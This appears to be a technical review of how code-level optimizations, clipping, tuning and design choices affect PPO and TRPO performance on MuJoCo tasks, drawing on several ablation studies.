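On Walker2d, PPO scored 501 points more than TRPO. The table offers two routes from one to the other. Adding the code-level optimizations to TRPO first gives TRPO+ and a gain of 259 points, and switching to the clipped objective then adds 242. Switching to the clipped objective first gives PPO-M and a loss of 56 points, after which the code-level optimizations add 557. The code-level share of PPO's lead is therefore 52 percent by the first route and 111 percent by the second. Neither order has a better claim to be the right one, so the fairest single figure is the average of 259 and 557, which is 408 points or 81 percent. (Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint result among several contributors.)

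On Hopper, PPO leads TRPO by 470 points. The code-level optimizations add 423 points to TRPO and 371 to PPO. By the same calculation, their average contribution is 397 points, or 84 percent of the lead. On Humanoid, PPO leads by only 220 points. The optimizations add 444 points to TRPO and 132 to PPO, for an average of 288. This exceeds the lead because switching from TRPO's step rule to PPO's lowers the score by 68 points on average.

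| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Code-level gain, code first | Code-level gain, step rule first | Average code-level gain | Average gain from clipped step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 259 | 557 | 408 | 93 |
| Hopper | 470 | 423 | 371 | 397 | 73 |
| Humanoid | 220 | 444 | 132 | 288 | −68 |

The averages do not show how strongly the step rule and the code-level optimizations interact. On Walker2d, the optimizations helped PPO more than twice as much as they helped TRPO, while on Humanoid they helped TRPO more than three times as much as they helped PPO. Ablating them with only one algorithm can therefore give a poor estimate of how much they help another.

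Engstrom and colleagues summarized their results with two metrics, the average algorithmic improvement (AAI) and the average code-level improvement (ACLI):

$$\text{AAI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{TRPO+}|,\ |\text{PPO-M} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

$$\text{ACLI} = \max\{|\text{PPO} - \text{PPO-M}|,\ |\text{TRPO+} - \text{TRPO}|\}$$

AAI and ACLI are both maxima, although each has "average" in its name. AAI is the larger of the two effects of changing the step rule, and ACLI is the larger of the two effects of adding the code-level optimizations. AAI is 242 on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid, while ACLI is 557, 421 and 444 (the scores in the table give 423 for Hopper). Averaging the two effects instead gives 149, 73 and 156 for the step rule and 408, 397 and 288 for the code-level optimizations, which still have the larger effect on all three tasks.

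The absolute values are a bigger problem than the maxima, because they don't show which algorithm scored higher. On Humanoid, the "improvement" of 224 points is the amount by which PPO scored below TRPO+. Without the code-level optimizations, PPO's clipped step scored 88 points higher than TRPO's step.

### Where the step rule still mattered

Engstrom and colleagues compared the step rules on three tasks, with the code-level optimizations in both algorithms or in neither. In three of the six comparisons, the reward intervals do not overlap: PPO beat TRPO+ on Walker2d, TRPO+ beat PPO on Humanoid, and PPO-M beat TRPO on Humanoid. Only Hopper showed no clear difference either with or without the optimizations. The experiment supports the claim that the code mattered more than the step rule, but it doesn't support the paper's further statement that the choice of core algorithm did not seem to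 affect reward significantly in these matched comparisons.

The tuning was also uneven. Every algorithm went through a grid search, but PPO took its code-level configuration from Baselines, while TRPO+ and PPO-NoClip had theirs tuned in the search. TRPO+ also received a schedule that could change its KL limit during training. Engstrom and colleagues added this schedule as a counterpart to learning-rate annealing, which is a reasonable substitution, but it did not come from the PPO code.

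Part of the gain from TRPO to TRPO+ may therefore come from choosing the best of many configurations. The gain from PPO-M to PPO doesn't have this problem, and it amounts to 111 percent of PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d, 79 percent on Hopper and 60 percent on Humanoid. Even without TRPO+, then, the results on all three tasks support the abstract's main claim that code-level optimizations account for most of PPO's gain over TRPO. The conference version, *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, makes the same claim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* states the finding more cautiously, attributing "a large part" of PPO's behavior relative to TRPO to choices in the code.

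On Humanoid, the wider search may explain some of TRPO+'s lead over PPO. The winning TRPO+ configuration also used λ = 0.85 in GAE, compared with 0.95 for PPO and plain TRPO, and λ is not one of the nine code-level optimizations. On Walker2d, TRPO+ lost to PPO despite the same tuning advantage, which strengthens the evidence that clipping helped on that task.

Two details of the setup are unclear. The main text describes PPO-M as using a fixed learning rate, but the appendix mentions a search over learning-rate schedules. If PPO-M annealed its learning rate, it already had one of the nine optimizations, and the comparison with PPO understates their combined effect. The hyperparameter tables also list a gradient-clipping threshold of −1 for PPO, so clipping was presumably off, even though it is the ninth optimization on the list. The confidence intervals measure only how much results varied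 between runs with the chosen settings, so they don't account for these ambiguities or for luck in the grid searches.

### What keeps PPO's updates small

The reward comparison leaves open whether clipping limits policy changes as intended. For one recorded action, the gradient of the clipped objective is

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = \begin{cases} \rho_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{if } |\rho_t - 1| < \epsilon \ \text{ or } \ (\rho_t - 1)\hat{A}_t < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

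The first step on each batch is unclipped, so it can raise the ratio of a good action from 1 to, say, 1.5. The gradient from that action then drops to zero, so it stops pushing the ratio up but doesn't pull it back toward the limit of 1.2. Other actions still change the shared weights, and Adam still moves partly in the direction of earlier gradients, so the ratio can drift further.

Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on Humanoid and, every 25 steps, recorded the largest probability ratio in the batch and the mean KL divergence between successive policies. The largest ratio consistently exceeded 1 + ε for both PPO and PPO-M, but the mean KL stayed small for both compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. Measurements on states and actions not used for training were similar.

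A large maximum ratio and a small mean KL can easily occur together. Suppose a policy draws a single torque from a Gaussian, and an update shifts the mean by 0.3 standard deviations without changing the width. The KL divergence is 0.3²/2 = 0.045, which is within TRPO's limit. But the probability density of an action two standard deviations from the old mean, in the direction of the shift, rises by a factor of exp(0.3 × 2 − 0.045), or about 1.74, far above the clipping limit of 1.2. About 47 of 2,048 recorded actions would lie at least that far out on that side. A ratio above the limit therefore shows that clipping does not enforce the limit, but it does not show that the policy as a whole has changed too much.

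The code-level optimizations affected KL as well as reward. Although both versions used the same clipped objective, the mean KL rose throughout training with PPO-M, while with full PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Learning-rate annealing is a likely cause, since it makes later steps smaller, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. The measured agents also used the best settings from the grid search, which would probably have ruled out a learning rate that let the policy change too fast. The small KL values therefore come from well-tuned PPO and may not hold with other settings.

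Engstrom and colleagues suspected that this dependence on the optimizer makes PPO sensitive to its learning rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this sensitivity in *ANO*. When they raised the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 on six MuJoCo tasks, PPO's overall score fell by 54.5 percent. The score fell by only 0.9 percent with anchored neighborhood optimization, their replacement for clipping, which pulls a ratio back after it leaves the interval. On Atari games with ε = 0.1, an average of 7.88 percent of PPO's samples lay outside the interval, compared with 1.21 percent for the replacement. These results favor Zhang and colleagues' own method, but they fit the earlier analysis of the gradient.

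### PPO without clipping

PPO-NoClip sets ε to 10³², so clipping never takes effect. It scored slightly higher than PPO on Humanoid and somewhat lower on Hopper, with overlapping intervals on both tasks. On Walker2d it scored 425 points lower, and the intervals do not overlap. Engstrom and colleagues called the difference between the two algorithms small and wrote that PPO-NoClip "often" matches PPO, which is fair for two of the three tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes further and states that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably" from the full algorithm and that TRPO with the same additions matches PPO. The Walker2d results contradict both statements.

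PPO-NoClip also had a higher average than PPO-M on every task, although the intervals overlap on Walker2d. This comparison is more striking because PPO-M has clipping but lacks the code-level optimizations, so it should have scored higher if clipping were the main source of PPO's performance.

However, PPO and PPO-NoClip also differed in the hyperparameters selected by the search. PPO-NoClip used different values of λ (0.85 on Walker2d and Humanoid, and 0.925 on Hopper), different reward-clipping ranges on two of the tasks, and a nonzero weight on the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Its policy learning rates were also 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's, and the smaller steps probably helped limit changes to the policy, as clipping normally does.

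The difference in tuning may also explain why the unclipped objective did so badly in the PPO paper. An unclipped objective can fail badly with settings that suit the clipped one but do well with settings tuned for it. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that PPO with a very large ε is the same algorithm as PPO-NoClip, so an equally thorough search over PPO's settings, including ε, should find a configuration at least as good. Their experiment shows that a tuned PPO can work without clipping on some tasks, but not that clipping is useless.

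### Failures outside the benchmarks

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, looked for problems where clipping fails. (Chloe Hsu had also found a bug in Engstrom and colleagues' first PPO and TRPO code.) Their clearest example has a single state and 100 actions. About half the actions earn nothing, one earns 1, and the rest earn 0.5, all with a little noise. PPO with clipping settled on the 0.5-reward actions in about half of 20 runs.

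The cause is clipping combined with unlucky sampling. When a batch doesn't contain the best action, the objective rewards raising the probability of every mediocre action in it until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. After a few such batches, the policy samples the best action even less often, which makes more such batches likely. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy led to the best action in all 20 runs. The KL-penalized version has a convergence guarantee for problems of this kind that doesn't carry over to clipping.

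Hsu and colleagues used a high learning rate of 0.1 to make the failure appear quickly, but overly large steps do not seem to be the only cause, because clipped PPO still failed in 15 percent of runs when they cut the rate to 0.001. With 1,000 actions, the KL penalty also failed in most runs, finding the best action in around 30 percent of them, compared with less than 10 percent for clipping.

In a second example, the action is continuous, and the reward is high in a narrow band from −1.0 to −0.8 and pure noise elsewhere. The clipped policy moved toward the band and became less random, but after about ten rounds it jumped out and lost the reward. In a Gaussian policy, the gradient with respect to the mean is proportional to the action's distance from the mean divided by the variance, so a single action in the tail can produce a very large step as the policy narrows. Clipping can't prevent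 that step and provides no gradient to undo it. A KL penalty does provide a corrective gradient, which grows as the new policy moves away from the old one.

The third failure comes mainly from the Gaussian itself. When a smaller reward peak lies near the policy's starting point and a higher one lies further away, the policy tends to converge to the nearer one. Hsu and colleagues solved this example by starting with a uniform distribution over the allowed range. To do this, they replaced the Gaussian with a Beta distribution, which covers a bounded interval and is flat for suitable parameters. The Beta policy also fixed the second example.

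None of these failures appears in the usual benchmarks. MuJoCo tasks limit the range of each action and mostly have smooth rewards with a single peak. Atari games have 3 to 18 actions. The 100-action example seems more relevant to RLHF because language models have large vocabularies, but a pretrained model does not start out giving every token equal probability. Hsu and colleagues did not test language models.

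They ran ten seeds on each of eight MuJoCo tasks, where the choice of policy distribution mattered at least as much as the choice between clipping and a KL penalty. With Beta policies, the penalty matched or beat clipping on most tasks, but not on Humanoid. They concluded that clipping's advantage over a penalty was confined to MuJoCo benchmarks with Gaussian policies. Replacing the Gaussian with a Beta distribution doubled PPO's reward on Humanoid after a million steps, a larger relative gain than any Engstrom and colleagues got from the code-level optimizations.

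Reward scaling helped in both studies, but by different amounts. Hsu and colleagues found that it more than doubled the average reward on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, and that a constant multiplier worked as well as the running statistic in Baselines. When Engstrom and colleagues removed reward scaling along with all the other code-level optimizations, PPO's reward fell by only 15 to 17 percent on the same three tasks. Tuning is again a plausible reason for the difference. Engstrom and colleagues set separate learning rates for PPO-M, the version without the optimizations, and its critic's learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than the 0.00002 that Hsu and colleagues list for their MuJoCo runs. A critic with a low learning rate takes longer to adjust to large unscaled rewards. The measured value of a code-level optimization thus depends on whether the researchers retune the other settings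 after removing it.

### Stricter trust regions and newer comparisons

If neither the ratio clip nor the average KL limit strictly controls policy changes, a stricter method might depend less on the surrounding code. Otto, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Trust Region Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the limit into the policy network itself. An ordinary network proposes a Gaussian for each state, and a final layer moves the proposal back to the edge of the trust region if it lies too far from the old policy. For the mean, the layer computes

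$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu + \omega\,\mu_{old}}{1 + \omega}, \qquad \omega = \sqrt{\frac{D}{\epsilon_\mu}} - 1$$

where μ is the proposed mean, D is its squared distance from the old mean, measured relative to the old policy's covariance, and ε with the subscript μ is the largest allowed value of D. A proposal at four times the allowed squared distance gives ω = 1, so the layer returns the point halfway between the old mean and the proposal. A similar calculation limits the change in the covariance.

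The layer limits how much the policy can change in each state, whereas TRPO limits only the average change, so its policy can change a lot in one state if it changes little in the others. The method is still an approximation over a whole training run, because the layer requires the old policy as an input, and keeping every earlier policy would create an ever-growing stack of networks. Otto and colleagues therefore added a penalty that trains the underlying network to stay close to the layer's output. They reported rewards similar to or better than those of existing methods, with almost no dependence on particular implementation choices. This supports Engstrom and colleagues, who had attributed some of PPO's sensitivity to settings to its weak control over its updates.

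The closest thing to a recent replication comes from Zhang and colleagues, who included PPO and TRPO among the baselines for their new method. They ran all the algorithms in one codebase with the same networks, advantage estimators and evaluation procedure, using five seeds per task. On six MuJoCo tasks, the interquartile mean was 0.92 for PPO (95 percent interval 0.84 to 0.98) and 0.85 for TRPO (0.78 to 0.88), where 1 is the score of an expert trained with another algorithm. The small difference and overlapping intervals fit the finding that PPO has no large, general advantage over TRPO on these tasks when the surrounding code is the same.

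The Atari results were very different. Across 40 games, PPO's interquartile mean was 0.89 and TRPO's was 0.35, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Engstrom and colleagues tested no Atari games, so this gap does not contradict their data, but it is a good reason not to extend their conclusion beyond simulated robots. It also does not prove that clipping caused the difference, because Zhang and colleagues did not switch code-level optimizations on and off, and the details they held constant may suit PPO better than TRPO. Their best TRPO configuration used a KL limit of 0.01 on both benchmarks, whereas Engstrom and colleagues' searches selected limits between 0.04 and 0.13. Explaining the Atari gap would require running the combinations of step rule and code that Engstrom and colleagues tested on robots, this time on Atari and with separate tuning for each.

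## An ablation of more than 50 design choices with 250,000 agents

Engstrom and colleagues fully ablated only four code-level optimizations, and PPO code involves many choices outside their list, such as the width of each network and the way recorded steps go into minibatches. Andrychowicz, Stanczyk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*, examined more than 50 choices by training over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. (An actor-critic method trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic.) The study first appeared in 2020 as *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*

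### Why the choices have to vary together

Testing a design choice by changing it alone can mislead when choices interact. For example, RMSprop, an optimizer similar to Adam, can use momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that raising the momentum from 0 to 0.9 makes RMSprop's steps about ten times larger, because the effect of a steady gradient builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times its original size. A researcher who turns on momentum without lowering the learning rate is also testing larger steps, and may wrongly conclude that momentum is harmful.

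Changing one setting at a time is still common. *Policy Optimization in Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Action Spaces via Mixed Gradients* (2026) compares PPO with a new method, HPO, and checks whether better tuning would let PPO catch up. Four of its five alternative PPO configurations change a single setting, and the fifth changes two. None beat the baseline PPO, and the paper concludes that HPO's advantage is robust to tuning. But no configuration combines, for example, a weaker entropy bonus with a higher learning rate, so the check could easily have missed a better one.

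Testing every combination is impossible, because 50 choices with only two values each would give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, configurations. Sampling all the choices at random avoids testing every combination, but Andrychowicz and colleagues found that agents trained this way made little or no progress. A single bad value, such as a learning rate of the wrong order of magnitude, can stop an agent from learning. If each of 50 choices had a 10 percent chance of taking such a value, only about 0.5 percent of configurations would have none.

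The researchers sorted the choices into eight groups that seemed likely to interact internally: policy losses, network architecture, normalization and clipping, advantage estimation, training setup, timestep handling, optimizers, and regularization. For each group and task, they drew 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations, varying only the choices in that group and the learning rate, which they always included because it interacts with so many other choices. All other choices kept their values from a base configuration that already worked well. If each choice had a 10 percent risk of taking a bad value, varying ten choices instead of 50 would leave 35 percent of configurations without a bad value.

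The base configuration stayed close to the PPO defaults in Baselines but ran 256 simulators in parallel. Andrychowicz and colleagues checked that their code, when set up like Baselines, performed about as well as the PPO paper had reported.

### Scores and statistics

Each run lasted one million simulator steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and two million on Humanoid and Ant, a four-legged robot. The study trained three agents per configuration, each with a different seed. Across all groups and tasks, this plan comes to 330,000 agents, which is consistent with the paper's figure of "more than 250,000."

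Andrychowicz and colleagues froze the policy every 100,000 steps and averaged its return over 100 episodes, with exploration noise left on. An agent's score is the average of these measurements over the whole run, so it is proportional to the area under the learning curve and favors fast learners. For example, an agent that returns 0 at the first two of ten measurements and 2,000 at the other eight scores 1,600. An agent that returns 0 seven times and then 4,000 three times scores 1,200, although it finishes with twice the return. A configuration's score is the median of its three agents' scores, which limits the influence of one lucky or unlucky seed.

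Andrychowicz and colleagues analyzed these scores with two statistics. The first, the conditional 95th percentile, measures how well a particular value of a choice can perform when the other choices in its group suit it. In the policy-loss group, for example, 2,000 configurations per task are split among six losses, or about 333 per loss. The statistic for PPO's loss is the score that only the best 5 percent of its configurations exceed, roughly the 17th best. They interpret it as the performance to expect after a random search over about 20 configurations. (The chance that at least one of 20 random configurations lands in the top 5 percent is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.) They computed confidence intervals from the binomial distribution, which in this example would run from about the 25th-best score to about the 9th-best.

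The other statistic is how often each value appears among the top 5 percent of configurations in a group, which are the best 100 out of 2,000. Every value had the same chance of being drawn, so if the choice between two values makes no difference, each should appear in about half of these 100. A split of 90 to 10 would mean that good results depend heavily on one of the values.

Both statistics are designed to ignore the many configurations that performed badly. An average over all configurations would largely measure how well a value performs when other settings are poor, which matters less to a researcher who plans to tune those settings.

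### Policy losses, networks and the first actions

The policy-loss experiment compared PPO's clipped objective with five alternatives. The plain policy gradient does not correct for changes in the policy during repeated updates on the same batch. V-trace multiplies each action's gradient by the probability ratio, capped at a maximum. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) raises the probability of recorded actions with a weight that grows exponentially with the advantage. V-MPO works similarly but uses only the half of the actions with the highest advantages. The last loss, a limiting case of AWR and V-MPO, gives equal weight to every action with a positive advantage and excludes the rest.

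PPO's loss did best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. Random sampling could have disadvantaged losses that need precise settings, so Andrychowicz and colleagues also compared the losses at their best settings. PPO still did best on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the other three. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, but 0.1 or 0.5 was better on some. The plain policy gradient and V-trace did worse on every task, probably because they don't work well with repeated passes over the same data.

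The researchers were most surprised by how much the policy's initialization affected learning. Agents learned fastest when their first actions centered on zero, whatever the sensor readings, and had a fairly small spread. Shrinking the weights of the last policy layer by a factor of 100 makes the average action nearly independent of the readings, and this alone raised the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. The base configuration already had these small weights, so the experiment showed the value of a coding detail that papers rarely mentioned.

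The best initial standard deviation of the policy's actions was 0.5, rather than the base configuration's 1.0, on every task except Hopper, where higher values did better. The simulators accept actions between −1 and 1, so with a standard deviation of 1.0, about 32 percent of the first torques fall outside the range and are clipped to full force. With 0.5, about 5 percent do. Squashing the actions into the range with tanh instead of clipping them raised the HalfCheetah score by 30 percent, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suspected that most of this gain also came from smaller initial actions.

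Separate networks for the policy and the critic beat a shared network on four of five tasks. The researchers then repeated the architecture experiment with only separate networks, so that poor models would not distort the other comparisons. Widening the critic had no apparent downside, but the best policy width depended on the task. On HalfCheetah, the best agents had 16 to 32 units per layer in the policy and 256 in the critic. Two hidden layers worked well for both networks.

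Among the activation functions, tanh did best and ReLU worst. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU in the policy network improved PPO on HalfCheetah, but they tested it in only one configuration. Other choices hardly mattered, including the scale of the critic's last layer and whether the policy's learned standard deviation depended on the state.

### Normalization, advantages and data handling

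Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. This exception is odd because Mania and colleagues' random search needed about 30 times as many episodes on Hopper without normalization. Their method applies random changes of the same typical size to every weight, so observations with a large range can dominate. Adam adapts its step size to each weight, which may make PPO less dependent on the scale of its inputs.

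Value function normalization had a strong but inconsistent effect. It trains the critic to predict

$$\frac{\hat{V} - v_\mu}{\max(v_\sigma,\,10^{-6})}$$

where the numerator is the target return minus the running mean of past targets, and the denominator is their running standard deviation with a floor. The code then converts the critic's output back to the original scale. This normalization was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid and helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, but it did significant harm on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues were unsure why, and suspected that it changes how fast the critic learns. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference, and they found little evidence that clipping observations helped. Gradient clipping gave a small improvement, with almost no difference between thresholds.

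For advantage estimation, GAE and V-trace performed about equally well. Both beat N-step returns, which add up N rewards and then use the critic's prediction for the rest. A λ of 0.9 worked well on all tasks. Value function clipping hurt performance at every threshold tested. The Huber loss performed worse on every task than squared error, which penalizes large prediction errors more heavily.

These recommendations come from unusually short segments of experience. With 2,048 steps per batch and 256 simulators, each simulator contributes only eight consecutive steps before the critic's prediction replaces the remaining rewards. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, GAE would still give an error eight steps ahead 61 percent of its full weight, so the cutoff removes a lot of information. The advantage experiment also sampled runs with 64 and 128 simulators, but these had at most 32 consecutive steps. The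 best λ could differ with the 2,048-step segments used in the original robot experiments.

The training-setup experiment confirmed that using more simulators can hurt performance. On some tasks, performance fell sharply as the number rose from 64 to 256, probably because each recording was shorter. Making several passes over each batch was crucial for learning from limited data. The amount of data per batch also mattered considerably, but splitting it into minibatches of up to 256 steps did no apparent harm.

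A less obvious problem was stale advantages. In the base configuration, each pass has 32 minibatches, so by the start of the tenth pass the critic has changed 288 times while the advantages still reflect its original predictions. The researchers tried recomputing the advantages at the start of every pass, before shuffling the individual steps into minibatches. This did best of the four minibatch methods they compared. Two of the others kept each recording together, which allows up-to-date advantages but makes each minibatch less varied.

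### Timesteps, optimizers and regularization

The discount factor mattered a great deal, and 0.99 was a reasonable choice on every task. Repeating each action for two simulator steps improved results on two of the five tasks. Treating episodes that reached the time limit differently had no effect, probably because the limit was long, at 1,000 steps.

Adam and RMSprop performed similarly, and Adam's default learning rate of 0.0003 did well on all tasks. Annealing the learning rate to zero improved the score on four tasks, by 15 percent on Ant and by very little on the other three.

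The regularization experiment tested entropy bonuses and several kinds of KL limits and penalties. None helped significantly except on HalfCheetah, where every constraint helped almost regardless of its threshold. Andrychowicz and colleagues took this as a sign that the gain came from the strong penalty at the start of training, before the program had adjusted it, rather than from the constraint itself. They suggested that PPO's loss already limits policy changes and that careful initialization already provides enough exploration, making the added terms redundant.

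### Comparison with the PPO and TRPO study

Initialization mattered in both large ablations, and neither gives a reason to keep value function clipping. Engstrom and colleagues found annealing necessary for PPO's highest rewards, but Andrychowicz and colleagues considered it secondary.

Gronauer, Gottwald and Diepold (2021), in *The Successful Ingredients of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, tested annealing in PyBullet, another physics simulator. In 256 runs per task, they switched each of seven code-level optimizations on or off at random, then compared average performance with and without each one. Annealing improved performance by 30.7 percent on average, close to the 34.3 percent from observation normalization. The scoring probably explains much of the disagreement. Gronauer and colleagues measured returns at the end of ten million steps, and Engstrom and colleagues compared final rewards.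 A score averaged over the whole run barely reflects an improvement that comes mainly at the end, when annealing has made the updates small.

The two studies also differ on whether rescaling helps. Engstrom and colleagues counted reward scaling among the necessary steps, and their tests included Walker2d, where Andrychowicz and colleagues found value normalization harmful. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to having turned off value function clipping in that experiment. Clipping sets a fixed limit on how far value predictions may move, which is tight when returns are in the thousands but loose after normalization, so scaling may have helped in the earlier study partly by making the clipping less restrictive. The techniques also differ, because reward scaling changes the rewards and therefore the advantages, while value normalization changes only what the critic has to predict.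 Andrychowicz and colleagues did not test reward scaling.

The study's most important conflict with other work is over the trust region. Andrychowicz and colleagues concluded that limiting policy changes was crucial because the plain policy gradient and V-trace, the only losses without such a limit, did worse. But below its cap on importance weights, V-trace's gradient matches that of PPO-NoClip, the unclipped PPO that came close to full PPO on two of Engstrom and colleagues' three tasks. Gronauer and colleagues also found that an unclipped gradient did only slightly worse than PPO and TRPO when it used GAE or V-trace advantages.

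Tuning is a likely reason for this conflict too, since PPO-NoClip's policy learning rates (0.00002 to 0.00007) were near or below the bottom of the range that Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled. The policy-loss experiment kept nearly everything else at values that suited PPO, so it supports PPO's loss as a safe default in PPO-like code but doesn't show that unclipped losses must fail. It also doesn't test PPO's lead over TRPO, because TRPO was not among the six losses.

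### Interactions across groups

The grouped design measures interactions within a group but not between groups. Value function clipping was in the advantage group and value normalization was in the normalization group, so the experiments could not test whether one depends on the other. Initialization and regularization also never varied together, so the suggestion that good initialization makes an entropy bonus redundant is untested.

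Gronauer and colleagues randomized all seven of their code-level steps at once and found a clear interaction between two of them. Advantage normalization helped when reward scaling was off but hurt when it was on, so they recommended using only one of the two. An experiment that varied advantage normalization with reward scaling always on would have shown only the harm.

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested far fewer settings but tried every combination. They gave four PPO settings five values each: the two learning rates, λ, and the strength of the entropy bonus. With seven versions of PPO, five simulated-robot tasks and 200 seeds, this took over 4.3 million runs. They defined the sensitivity of an algorithm as

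$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \Gamma(e,h)$$

where E is the set of tasks and Γ(e, h) is the normalized score of configuration h on task e. This is the average score with separate tuning for each task, minus the best average that a single configuration achieves on all of them. Suppose one configuration scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8. Separate tuning gives an average of 0.85, but either configuration alone averages only 0.6, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

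All three forms of advantage normalization that Adkins and colleagues tried raised the separately tuned score, but they also raised sensitivity, and for two of them sensitivity rose more than the score did. A researcher who adopts one of these without retuning may see little of the reported gain. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that advantage normalization had almost no effect, possibly because their experiment on it used no entropy bonus. Without that bonus, Adam largely cancels a constant change in the scale of the gradient. Every configuration in Adkins and colleagues' larger grid had an entropy bonus, and the right strength for that bonus depends on the size of the advantages.

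### Effects of the base configuration

The study's own results are evidence against several settings in its base configuration: a shared network for policy and critic, value function clipping, and an initial standard deviation of 1.0. Most of the groups that did not vary these settings kept them. The groups' 95th-percentile scores show how much the fixed settings could matter.

| Group | Configurations per task | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Humanoid | Walker2d |
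|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy losses | 2,000 | 1,727 | 1,080 | 1,297 | 1,630 | 565 |
| Network architecture | 4,000 | 2,494 | 2,120 | 1,349 | 2,382 | 637 |
| Normalization and clipping | 2,000 | 2,287 | 1,716 | 1,662 | 2,165 | 1,564 |
| Advantage estimation | 4,000 | 2,114 | 1,535 | 1,777 | 2,374 | 1,185 |
| Training setup | 2,000 | 2,484 | 1,673 | 1,853 | 2,655 | 1,431 |
| Timestep handling | 2,000 | 1,654 | 1,235 | 1,675 | 2,158 | 810 |
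| Optimizers | 2,000 | 2,388 | 1,124 | 1,728 | 2,726 | 797 |
| Regularization | 4,000 | 2,600 | 1,870 | 1,707 | 2,832 | 814 |

On Walker2d, the best of the 2,000 configurations in the policy-loss group scored 1,351, while 5 percent of those in the normalization group scored above 1,564. Value function clipping and value normalization both held agents back on this task, and the normalization experiment turned off the clipping and made value normalization optional. PPO's lead over the other losses on Walker2d therefore comes from comparing agents that all learned slowly, and it might shrink or grow in a better configuration.

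### Five tasks, small networks and short runs

All five tasks reward a simulated robot for moving forward, and some of the advice may not hold even for other kinds of robot control. Gronauer and colleagues, who also tested robot arms, found that reward scaling helped on four of their five locomotion tasks but on none of the arm tasks, and that observation normalization did not help on Reacher, whose sensor readings are already small. They also found Kaiming uniform weight initialization the most robust, while Andrychowicz and colleagues rated the same scheme, under the name He uniform, as one of the two worst.

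*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) covers a much wider range of tasks, with 57 continuous-control environments and a separate analysis of Atari games. It measures a hyperparameter's importance by the rank correlation between its value and the score. Rank correlation detects steady trends but can miss the importance of a hyperparameter that works best in the middle of its range, as the initial standard deviation did on most of the five MuJoCo tasks.

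Robot training now also uses larger networks and batches than the 2020 experiments, whose default networks had two layers of 64 units. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) used layers of 512, 256 and 128 units and batches of 98,304 steps. Five passes in minibatches of 24,576 give 20 gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the base configuration, so the advantages become less outdated before the next batch. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026), a single batch from 4,096 simulators contains 2,457,600 steps, more than an entire training run in the 2020 study.

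Both of these papers depart from some of the study's recommendations, using ELU or Leaky ReLU activations instead of tanh and initial standard deviations of 0.7 or 1.0 instead of 0.5. The stabilization paper does keep observation normalization. Neither paper compares its settings with the recommended ones, so their choices are not evidence that the recommendations fail at larger scale. The embodiment paper explains that it followed common practice in legged locomotion and tuned on only a small subset of its roughly 1,000 robot designs, because a separate search for each would have been impractical.

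## Reward scaling, reward clipping and advantage normalization

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can determine whether PPO finds that policy. PPO implementations therefore rescale rewards before computing advantages, and rescale advantages before updating the policy. Ablations on control tasks gave mixed results for these steps. Engstrom and colleagues needed reward scaling to get PPO's highest scores, Andrychowicz and colleagues saw little effect from advantage normalization, and Gronauer and colleagues found that advantage normalization hurt when reward scaling was already on. Tracing a constant reward multiplier through the algorithm explains part of this disagreement.

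### Dividing by the spread of the return

The reward scaling in Baselines works with a running sum R that starts at zero. After every simulator step, the program

1. multiplies R by γ and adds the new reward;
2. updates a running estimate of R's standard deviation with the result;
3. divides the new reward by that standard deviation and passes the quotient to the learning algorithm.

In symbols,

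$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde{r}_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{sd}(R_1,\dots,R_t)}$$

Suppose the rewards are independent of each other and have standard deviation s. The variance of R then settles at

$$s^2\left(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{s^2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 0.99, the variance of R is about 50 times s², so its standard deviation is about 7.1 times that of a single reward. After scaling, the standard deviation is about 0.14 for a single reward and about 1 for the discounted sum. The critic predicts discounted sums, so its targets now have a similar spread on every task. Real rewards are seldom independent. A robot that runs fast at one step usually runs fast at the next, which makes the sums vary more and the divisor larger.

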